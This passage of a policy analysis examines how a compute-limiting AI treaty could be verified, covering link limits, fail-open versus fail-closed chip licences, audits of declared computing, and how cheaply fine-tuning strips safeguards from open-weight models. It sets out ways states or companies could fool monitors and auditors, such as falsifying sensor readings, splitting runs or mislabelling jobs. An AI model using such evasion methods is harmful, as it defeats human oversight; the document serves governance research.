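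The experiment also left out two common ways to improve an existing model. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Most of that work is inference, so its traffic may look much less suspicious than pre-training traffic. The other is training that changes only a small fraction of a model's weights. Link limits may therefore work worst against improving an existing model, which is the form of evasion that needs the least hardware.

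Four chips are also a poor stand-in for a modern data centre. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that each group of chips training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, would send and receive about 268 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips running the same model for customers would need only 1.4 megabytes per second. These figures suggest that the gap persists at full scale, but better decentralised training could close much of it. Covenant-72B sent about 0.22 bits per weight instead of 16, once every 30 batches. If two groups of chips used the same methods on the larger model, each would need:

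268 × 10⁹ ÷ (16 ÷ 0.22) ÷ 30 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁸ bytes per second

That is about 120 megabytes per second, still about 85 times as much as inference. With 500 batches between exchanges, it would be about 7 megabytes per second, only five times as much as inference. Nobody has shown that a model this large would still train well with both reductions at once, but the parties to a treaty that relied on link limits would have to keep testing those limits against the newest training methods.

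Link limits also don't prevent training inside a single group. A rack of 72 B200 chips running at 40% of its top 8-bit speed performs about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. It would reach the MIRI draft's limit on post-training, 10²³ FLOP, in nine days without sending anything over a limited link. Enforcing that limit would require much smaller groups, which might be too small to run the largest models efficiently. A treaty with a cap near the frontier could allow groups of 72.

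### If a state removes the equipment openly

When a state switches off the monitoring at a declared site, the inspecting body knows almost at once. Reports and camera feeds stop, and any inspectors at the site can see what is happening. In December 2002 North Korea broke the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear site, then expelled its inspectors. This was widely known within days, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later.

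Training a model takes much less time. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their top 8-bit speed performs 7.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It would pass the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half hours and match the largest existing runs in 73 days. Other governments could not realistically react before the site passed the cap. They would have about ten weeks to prevent a run as large as today's largest, unless the state had already done part of it in secret.

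Equipment also fails for innocent reasons. If a monitoring device broke down once every ten years on average, a site with 1,000 of them would lose about two a week. The treaty would need a rule for this, such as a short deadline for repairs during which the affected chips stay off. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as they do in nuclear inspections. Inspectors then don't need to prove what the chips did while unmonitored.

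Inspectors who live at the site are one fallback, because they can report what they see even if every device fails. They can't physically stop a government from running its own chips, but it would have to expel them to work out of their sight, which would make its intentions obvious. Satellites could still show whether the cooling equipment is running, since the site's location is already known.

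Cutting the power works better against companies than against states. A government that discovers a violation can disconnect a private data centre within minutes. If the government itself is breaking the treaty, outsiders cannot cut the power because the state controls the grid and the guards. Inspectors could install a circuit breaker under their own seal, but the state's engineers could bypass it.

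Chips with time-limited licences would stop working when their licences expired, without anyone entering the building. The time left on the licences determines how much computation the chips could do before then. The table gives this amount for 100,000 chips as fast as H100s, on the same assumptions as above.

| Time left on the licence | Training compute before the chips stop | Compared with the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP |
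|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.3 times |
| 1 day | 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 times |
| 1 week | 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 48 times |
| 30 days | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 205 times |
| 90 days | 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 616 times |

A one-week licence would keep the site well below the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of the largest runs, but not below the draft's cap. To keep the site below the cap, the inspecting body would have to renew licences every few hours, and a brief network fault could then shut down the site. The inspecting body could instead license a fixed number of operations, but a busy inference site also needs a great many operations and could divert them to training.

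### If a state defeats the equipment in secret

A state that wants to avoid an immediate crisis would leave the equipment in place and make it send false reports. If the deception were good enough, the equipment would give no warning and the site would look normal to the inspecting body, which might discover the deception weeks or years later, or never.

Inspectors' main protection is comparing measurements from different devices. If the network monitor shows an idle cluster while the power meter shows full load, something is wrong. To avoid detection, an evader has to falsify both readings consistently, which is much harder if each side has examined the devices, sealed them and kept the owner's software out of them. Software that depends on the owner's honesty adds little protection, however many copies are running.

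The supply chain is another weak point, because a country that makes the chips, or the devices that monitor them, could build in a hidden flaw and use it later. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features inside the chips. Devices outside the chips are simpler, so experts from both sides have a better chance of checking them thoroughly.

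Signed reports are also only as reliable as the cryptography behind them. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. This suggests that inspectors should be able to replace a device's signature method without replacing the device.

Visits remain the best fallback, provided that the owner can't predict them. Suppose that inspectors arrive unannounced once every 30 days on average, and that tampering is visible while a forbidden run is under way. The chance that at least one visit falls within a run lasting *d* days is:

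1 − e^(−*d*/30)

The chance that an inspection visit falls during the run is 91% for a 73-day run, but only 0.5% for the three and a half hours that a large site needs to pass the draft's cap. Seals improve the odds of detection because inspectors can still find a broken seal at the next visit, long after the run has finished. Staff who know about the tampering may also report it, and more staff have to know if the deception must cover meters, taps and seals.

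### If the chips never had the equipment

A time-limited licence cannot restrict chips that work without one. The inspecting body would receive no alarm, because these chips send no signal that could be lost. If the chips are also missing from the register, inspectors have to find them first.

But the register will also include many chips without built-in protection, such as the H100s already in data centres and, unless Chinese manufacturers adopt the same designs, every chip that Huawei makes. At a declared site, inspectors can surround these chips with external equipment: taps or limits on the links, power meters, sealed cabinets and cameras. Inspectors could install the simplest devices within weeks, but the stronger ones still need development.

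The remaining danger is that the owner removes the equipment or moves the chips elsewhere. Older chips would keep working after the monitoring ended, and the inspecting body would have no technical way to stop them. It could only try to stay at the site, watch it from outside and persuade the state to cut the power. Governments could pay owners to exchange old chips for protected ones, starting with the largest sites. If a treaty took effect before protected chips existed, it would have to rely on people when monitoring ended.

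### Whether chips should stop when monitoring stops

A system "fails open" if it keeps running when its safety equipment breaks, and "fails closed" if it stops. Nvidia's monitoring software fails open, so a customer who loses contact with the monitoring service keeps all of their computing power. According to 3DTested, the software only observes, and Nvidia could not switch off its chips even if it learned that they had been smuggled into China.

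Monitoring software that fails open, so that the chips keep running if it stops working, is easier to accept and limits the harm from mistakes. Hospitals, banks and power companies may all depend on the same data centres, and a monitoring fault should not shut them down. But a state that decides to break the treaty can ignore equipment that fails open. The equipment provides a warning, which is useful only if other governments can act on it in time.

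Chips that fail closed would give governments that time, but whoever controls the renewals could switch off another country's chips. No government that relies on AI for its economy or its armed forces would readily accept this. During a war or a trade dispute, a rival could withhold renewals for reasons unrelated to the treaty, and a hacker who stole the signing key could do the same.

Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of verification equipment for enforcement, but the voting rule is hard to design. If either Washington or Beijing could renew a licence alone, a cheating government would renew its own. If both had to agree, each could shut down the other's chips by refusing. A vote among five countries, with three needed for renewal, would in principle remove both problems, but each superpower would have to trust countries that the other might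 pressure or bribe.

Longer licences make a sudden shutdown less threatening, since a country would have time to negotiate or prepare replacements, but they also give a cheating state more time to train. A 30-day licence seems a tolerable compromise for a treaty aimed at frontier training runs, because even a site with 100,000 chips would use less compute in that time than today's largest runs. However, a state with several such sites could link them and exceed that level.

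A missed renewal could also trigger a tamper-resistant limiter that slows the links between groups of chips to about 1 megabyte per second, rather than shutting the chips down. Customers would still get answers from models that were already running, but large training runs would become very slow. This seems more acceptable than a complete shutdown because it would do much less damage in a dispute. It would have the same weaknesses as any link limit, including the doubts about reinforcement learning.

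China can also protect itself by using its own chips, and its incentive to do so grows with the power a foreign authority has over American chips. Fail-closed chips would therefore work best as part of a treaty that applied the same design to American, Chinese and other hardware from the start. If only the United States imposed them, it would probably drive Chinese buyers towards chips that nobody outside China can monitor.

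### American law and Chinese reactions

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would choose how exporters must check that chips haven't gone to forbidden destinations. The options include visits to customers' sites, written assurances from companies and the use of signal delay to check a chip's location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

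Written assurances would be nearly worthless under a treaty, since a cheater could sign them too. Rehman also objects that the bill calls the visits "periodic" and doesn't require them to be unannounced. The bill would require exporters to report tampering, but only after a reasonable time to check or repair the equipment. The original version set a 180-day deadline for basic measures and tamper reports, which the revised version extends to a year.

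The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia didn't comment. The introduction of Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account, at least for checks that assume an honest owner. In December Nvidia's chief executive told senators that the company had deployed the tool but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

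Supporters have tried to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence act, which Congress nearly always approves. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version of the defence act by mid-October. Lawmakers were still negotiating over the Chip Security Act in November.

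House Republicans then published a new text of the defence act, which had not yet become law when RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) described it on 9 December. The text would limit shipments of certain chips to China to half the volume sold for use in the United States. It would also require the Commerce Department to refuse all licences to export the most advanced chips to companies from China, Russia and several other countries. RIA Novosti's account doesn't mention location checks. A limit on shipments would reduce the number of chips China receives, but it wouldn't help anyone verify what China uses them for.

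After reports in July that the Senate would add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defence act, the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The statement was about trade and supply chains, not the risk of a remote shutdown. But China had raised security concerns a year earlier, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market.

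China might accept location checks more readily if a treaty applied them to both sides. The Chip Security Act would cover only chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so it would give Chinese inspectors no information about the American data centres they would most want to check.

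## Checking a company's account of its computing

A company can break a compute treaty even if it registers its chips, leaves the meters and cameras alone and files every report on time, because it can still give a false account of what the chips were doing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) has auditors check the declared work and look for anything undeclared, as treaty inspectors do. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI companies to slow down.

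### How to falsify the account

The simplest way for a company to evade the limit is to mislabel a training run, which it could log as customer service, weather simulation or safety research. Some labels are open to honest dispute, because an experiment that makes a model easier to supervise may also make it more capable. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists deciding which activities to count as one of the main difficulties for any accounting standard. If a company makes that decision itself, it will tend to decide in its own favour.

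A company can also divide one training run into many jobs. It stops each job before it is large enough to report, saves the weights and continues from them in a new job. The MIRI draft sets an approval level of 10²² FLOP and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a little over 100 jobs just below the approval level would reach the cap. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a large bank transaction to avoid reporting rules. The jobs may run one after another or, as in decentralised training, at the same time under several accounts.

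A company can also keep a training run out of its own records by having a subsidiary or a friendly firm rent chips abroad, train the model there and send back the weights. Everything the parent company reports about its own data centres may then be true.

### Counting the hours

Take a company with 100,000 H100s. The auditor starts from the chip register, which gives the chip-hours available in a year:

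100,000 × 8,760 = 876 million chip-hours

The company's log then has to explain all of them:

chip-hours available = declared jobs + repairs and idle time + unexplained hours

Suppose that the company hides 2% of the total, or 17.5 million chip-hours, and uses them for training with 8-bit numbers at 40% of top speed:

(17.5 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This much compute is 50 times the draft's limit on pre-training, a tenth of what the largest runs so far have used, and more than twice the equivalent compute of Rahman's simulated $3.8 billion network. The company could get it without buying more chips, by setting aside 2,000 chips all year or using the whole site for a week.

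The 100,000 chips could together perform 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the auditor would have to account for all but 0.04% of that total, or what 40 chips could perform in a year. If the treaty instead capped training runs at the size of today's largest, an error of 20% would be tolerable.

Adding up the hours is far too imprecise to reach 0.04%, because auditors don't know exactly how efficiently a job should run. If the company's software reaches 40% of the chips' top speed but the company reports 39.2%, its declared work appears to fill the whole year when it really took 98% of it, which conceals the other 2%. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best possible efficiency of a given job as an open research problem. The company's own usage statistics don't settle the matter either, because whoever controls the host machine can reset or forge the counters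 on a chip (*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, 2026).

### Re-running samples of the work

Auditors can test the labels by repeating small parts of the declared work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to do this for fine-tuning:

1. While the model trains, the company saves the intermediate results that pass between blocks of the model's layers.
2. It sends the client a hash of each saved result, a short code that would change if anyone altered the numbers.
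3. After the run, the client chooses which training steps and layers to check.
4. A protected processor repeats those calculations and compares the results with the saved ones.

The company can't change the record afterwards, because the client already has the hashes. The method is meant for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model, but treaty auditors could use it too. They could also require every job to start from either random weights or the recorded final weights of an earlier job, which would link the parts of a divided run.

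Re-running a training run doesn't always give exactly the same numbers, because different types of chip produce slightly different results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes this as a key obstacle for an auditor who wants to replicate a run. Auditors could keep some chips of every type or accept results that are close enough, though any tolerance leaves some room for cheating. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need tests that detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run.

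A company may eventually be able to prove its claims about inference without a re-run. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, and suggests they could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Such a proof covers only the answers a company submits, so it does not show what the other chips were doing.

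How many samples would an auditor need? Suppose that the auditor picks them at random in proportion to chip-hours, and that re-running a falsely labelled job always exposes it. For a 95% chance of hitting at least one false job, when these make up a share *h* of the total, the number of samples is:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *h*)

| Share of chip-hours hidden | Training compute gained in a year | Compared with the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | Samples needed |
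|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Equal | 7,500 |
| 2% | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 times | 149 |
| 6% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 150 times | 49 |
| 20% | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 500 times | 14 |

If a re-run exposed a false label only half the time, the auditor would need about twice as many samples. Repeating an hour's work on an eight-chip server for each of 7,500 samples would take 60,000 chip-hours, less than 0.01% of the company's computing for the year. Staff time would be the main constraint, because someone has to decide whether each job was permitted, and 7,500 a year is about 30 every working day.

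Sampling could therefore be accurate enough even for the draft's strict cap, as long as the hidden work is in the log under a false label. Sampling can't find work that the company never logged. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which would give auditors independent evidence to compare with the log.

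### Comparing the log with power, spending and staff

Electricity use is another independent check. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 150 megawatts, so the hidden 2% would draw about 3 megawatts. Metering the whole site might show that supposedly idle chips were busy, but it couldn't reliably distinguish training from inference.

A sensor on each chip may be able to detect undeclared training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded it for 23.4 hours. Software learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or running a model, without seeing any examples of training. Kimpson then mixed bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, into ordinary inference. The software detected all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm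 in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Two earlier studies instead taught software to recognise training from examples. Their detection rates fell sharply when training was disguised in certain ways, in one case to 43%.

The weak point of Kimpson's method is the initial recording. If the company secretly trains a model while the auditor records what permitted work looks like, the software may classify training as normal and never raise an alarm. In one test, adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level completely hid one form of training.

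The experiment was also much smaller than a real data centre, using a single chip and a model with only 168 million weights. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but the true rate would have to be thousands of times lower before anyone could follow up every alarm.

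Financial records are more useful for finding computing done outside the company. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, 17.5 million chip-hours cost $35 million, which ought to appear in the accounts of the company or a subsidiary. The auditor would need to compare the books of the parent company and its subsidiaries with cloud providers' invoices.

If the purpose of a sampled job is unclear, the auditor can ask the engineer who started it what it was for, then ask a colleague separately.

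### Rented chips and foreign affiliates

Seferis and Fist propose that cloud providers use the records they already keep to report large jobs to a central regulator. The regulator would add up each customer's jobs and count parallel jobs together if they exchanged a lot of data. A customer could disguise training by adding fake internet traffic, but this wouldn't reduce the computing the training needs.

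The regulator would also flag customers whose chips were collectively fast enough to train a forbidden model within about three years, or 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds. For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, on the usual assumptions, that means:

10²⁶ ÷ (9.5 × 10⁷) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1,300 H100s

Few customers rent that many. Under the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, however, the figure is 13, so the regulator would have to investigate anyone who rented two ordinary servers for a long time.

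Like Heim and Pilz, Seferis and Fist focus on frontier training, and they assume that fewer than ten providers can host it. They also expect parallel jobs to be detectable from the data they exchange, even if new methods cut the traffic 500-fold or 1,000-fold. Covenant-72B has since cut it about 4,400-fold. Each of its sites sent about 2 gigabytes every 20 minutes, and only the regularity of that traffic would stand out among a cloud provider's customers.

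Hidden ownership is probably a bigger problem than hidden traffic. A company that rents computing through five shell companies looks like five customers, and providers can't add up its total use unless they know who is behind the shell companies.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips rented abroad. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate whether anyone in a country under an American arms embargo directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. It also requires new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion.

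Treaty auditors would need the same ownership information, so the rule could be useful preparation. But the rule only controls who may use American chips and doesn't limit what they do with them. An auditor would still have to look for American companies training through foreign affiliates and for anyone renting Chinese chips in a third country.

### Dean and Larsen's proposal

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish audited accounts of their computing, perhaps every two weeks, and then shift much of that computing away from research that makes AI more capable. Each company would keep a database recording every job's chip-hours, type of chip, time, and the person or account responsible.

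The rest of the entry depends on the kind of work. For research, the company would record the code, the datasets and any further jobs or AI agents the job started. For inference, it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the results went into training. It would keep transcripts only if it hadn't promised customers it would delete them. AI systems and human reviewers would then classify the jobs, counting work as capabilities research if it made AI more capable in any way, even if it also improved safety.

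Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with invented figures for one company:

| Use of computing | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Each public report would describe a random sample of the projects that the company had classified as other research, perhaps 30 of them, chosen in proportion to their computing. Suppose that the 2% of hidden training made up part of the 11% in that category. The chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions would concern it is:

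1 − (1 − 2/11)³⁰ ≈ 99.8%

But the company writes the descriptions, so the sample is useful only if an auditor checks them against the code. The sample would also miss any training the company had labelled as customer service or idle time. A company with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 7% of a year's computing.

Dean and Larsen judge this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about computing done outside the company's own systems and capabilities research labeled as something else. Both could grow without deliberate fraud, as teams stretch definitions to meet a target. They think additional auditing could reduce the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

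If this means 6% of all the company's computing, it is three times the hidden share in the example above. The company could then perform 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP unnoticed, or 150 times the draft's cap, so the audit would be far too imprecise to enforce that treaty.

A check that is off by six percentage points may still be good enough for the proposal by Larsen and Dean. Their blog post (2026) considers limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing. A company that exceeded the limit by six points would use 21% of its computing for such research, compared with 66% before the limit in their example. They estimate that the limit, starting in January 2027, would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year, although they stress that they are not very confident in any given detail. An error of that size would shorten the delay but leave much of it intact.

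A percentage error also matters more as companies grow. A company with 2 million H100-equivalents could use a 6% error to hide 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, three times the looser cap of 10²⁷ FLOP that some proposals set. To enforce that cap, auditors would have to reduce the error to 2%. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking totals, such as the share of computing that goes to training, won't be enough for an agreement between rivals. Auditors would also have to examine individual jobs.

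A stricter treaty that allowed companies only to run approved models might be easier to audit, because auditors wouldn't have to distinguish permitted from forbidden training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that this approach is arguably less technically demanding, but warns against relying on it entirely.

### Who does the auditing

American AI companies are about to get outside auditors, but not to check what the companies report about their computing. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and "morally binding" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

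*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire auditors to monitor the safety of their models, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing the December deadline. Monitoring model safety is a different job from accounting for every chip-hour, though an auditor with access to a company's systems would be well placed to start on that accounting.

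An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to overlook problems. The inspecting body could instead assign auditors, pay them from a common fund and rotate them between companies. Government officials could also do the audits. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Officials don't depend on the company for fees, but their government may want the company to stay ahead of foreign rivals.

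Volkswagen's diesel fraud shows that outsiders can expose a company that passes every official test. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the standard laboratory test, partly by detecting that the steering wheel hardly moved. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure exhaust from diesel cars on the road. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted up to 20 times the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that didn't fix the problems. It confessed in September 2015, after American regulators said they wouldn't approve its new diesel models without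 a proper explanation.

The researchers succeeded because they measured the cars in conditions that Volkswagen hadn't prepared for. Compute auditors would likewise have to choose samples at random and keep their own sensors, since a company that knew when it was being measured could comply only during the measurement. Auditors should also expect plausible technical excuses, and would need a way to withhold approval until the company had explained itself.

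### When a government protects its own company

American researchers and regulators exposed Volkswagen, a German company. A treaty likewise needs foreign auditors, because a government that wants its leading AI company to cheat can classify the company's records, appoint friendly auditors and falsify the electricity data. It can also provide a secret site. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a verification system for rival states, leaves secret sites out of its scope. In a discussion of the draft, its author agrees that the system fails if a government and its companies can build data centres that inspectors don't know about.

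The American measures so far would not reassure China, because Americans would do all the checking. Foreign auditors could compare the company's account with records outside its government's control, such as chip makers' sales and the invoices of foreign cloud providers. At the site, American and Chinese auditors could each choose half of the jobs to re-run, so that neither government could protect its own company by choosing the whole sample.

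Companies and governments have the most to fear from a rival's auditors, who would see code, training data and perhaps military work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose that the two sides build a data centre and both inspect it. The company would send its confidential records there, and the machines would run checks that both sides had approved in advance and release only the results. A Chinese auditor could then learn, without seeing the model, that a sampled American computing job matched its declaration.

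Such a centre would need hardware and software that neither side could secretly alter. Baker and colleagues list small clusters of this kind among the things that still have to be built. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

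## Preventing retraining outside supervised facilities

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can keep training it. Even if inspectors approved a training run, monitored every chip and re-ran samples of the work, someone could change the finished model elsewhere a day later. A model with 70 billion weights fits on a portable drive, and a connection of 100 megabits per second could send it in about three hours.

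People retrain finished models for two reasons. Some want to remove safeguards, the training that makes a model refuse requests such as helping to build a weapon. The knowledge is already in the weights, and retraining only stops the refusals. Others want to add capability, so the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. A treaty on training compute has some chance of preventing large gains in capability, but almost none of preventing the removal of safeguards.

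### How little compute it takes to remove safeguards

Suppose that someone fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens, roughly a hundred novels' worth of text:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

A retraining run of about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would take under five minutes on 16 H100s, the number anyone may keep without registering them. The run would be legal, because it uses only about 0.04% of the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring begins under the MIRI draft. To make it take 73 days, the limit on unregistered hardware would have to be less than a thousandth of one H100, and ordinary laptops would then have to be registered.

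The draft doesn't try to prevent retraining outside supervised facilities. Governments that worry about it would have to rely on laws against misuse, on safeguards that survive retraining, or on keeping model weights from people who would misuse them.

### Whether safeguards can survive retraining

At present, safeguards rarely survive modification. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) against nine kinds of modification. The models had up to 8 billion weights, and five had extra defences that other researchers had added. For each pairing of a model and a modification, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the results would have included models that answered any request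 but had lost most of their abilities.

Scores for answers to harmful requests ranged from 0 to 1, where 1 means full and convincing help. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one of the modifications, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller trial, a model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, so larger models don't seem to be safer.

The defences gave little protection. One lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any tampering, the defended model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the original. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood full-strength retraining. Some did better against deliberately weakened retraining, and in the best case one defence cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07.

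Retraining on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though much less. So an inspector who finds a model without safeguards can't assume that someone removed them on purpose.

Developers of defences against fine-tuning tend to report much better results than outsiders find. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), developers often describe models that withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers test the best of these models, the defences last for several hundred steps (individual adjustments of the weights).

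A more promising approach is to remove dangerous topics from the pre-training text, so that the model never learns them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained this way resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. That is a large improvement, but this much fine-tuning still takes little computing. For a model with 70 billion weights, it would take 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a little over two hours on 16 H100s. Casper and colleagues note that even attacks of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether finding suitable training data would be a more serious obstacle.

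Filtering training data also has gaps. It seems to work for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics or general tendencies such as producing abuse. One attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective. A model trained without data on biological weapons can still answer questions about them if the user supplies a textbook or scientific paper. In some fields, such as hacking, the knowledge attackers need is closely tied to what defenders need.

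These defences are meant to prevent particular kinds of misuse. They wouldn't stop anyone from making a model better at mathematics, programming or AI research, which is a more basic limitation for a treaty like the MIRI draft.

### What the post-training limit covers

The draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to stop large modifications to models that are already public. On a model with 70 billion weights, 10²³ FLOP is enough to train on about 240 billion tokens, or 24,000 times as much text as in the fine-tuning example. Yet 10²³ FLOP is only about 0.25% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

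An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could reach the limit in 73 days, although any run longer than 7.3 days would need approval. The draft applies its limits to each training run separately, however, and has no clause requiring successive runs on the same model to be added together. Eleven runs just short of 10²² FLOP would therefore give a model more than 10²³ FLOP of extra training without any single run being large enough to report.

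The inspecting body could argue that training with pauses is one run. The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, which could include a process with pauses. But it defines post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training", which suggests that each later run counts separately. A clause requiring all the training a model has received since the treaty began to be added together would remove the doubt.

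A clause that adds up the compute from every training run on a model could easily catch innocent people. People often fine-tune an open-weight model and publish the result, which others then fine-tune further. A student who fine-tuned the tenth version might push the total over the limit without knowing it. It would be fairer to add up only the runs by one person or by people working together.

Adding up the compute from separate runs would make the law clearer but wouldn't help inspectors find an unregistered cluster. It would mainly help after they had found one, when investigators had to decide whether saved copies of the model or records of the runs proved a violation.

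### How much capability post-training adds

The limit of 10²³ FLOP is low compared with the compute used in pre-training, but post-training can add more capability per operation. The best evidence comes from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Much of this training is reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much extra pre-training would have produced the same improvement:

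1. It takes a family of older models and fits a curve that relates their pre-training compute to their scores on a benchmark.
2. It finds the score of a reasoning model on the same benchmark.
3. It reads off the curve how much pre-training compute an older type of model would have needed to get that score.
4. It divides this by the compute of the model that the reasoning model was probably built from.

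On a set of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 outperformed GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, by a margin equivalent to about nine times as much pre-training. Across several science and mathematics benchmarks, the gain was equivalent to roughly ten times as much. Epoch thinks reasoning models such as o1 probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from.

The estimate is rough because Epoch had few models to compare and had to guess which models were built from which. The gains were largest on problems whose answers a computer can check, and about a tenth of the benchmarks showed no improvement. In the one family of models where Epoch could separate the causes, about half the gain came from letting the model write more before answering.

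This last point slightly favours the inspector, because part of the gain takes more compute every time someone uses the model. An evader with 16 chips could retrain a model but would have trouble running it on a large scale. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* answers this kind of argument by saying that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls fast.

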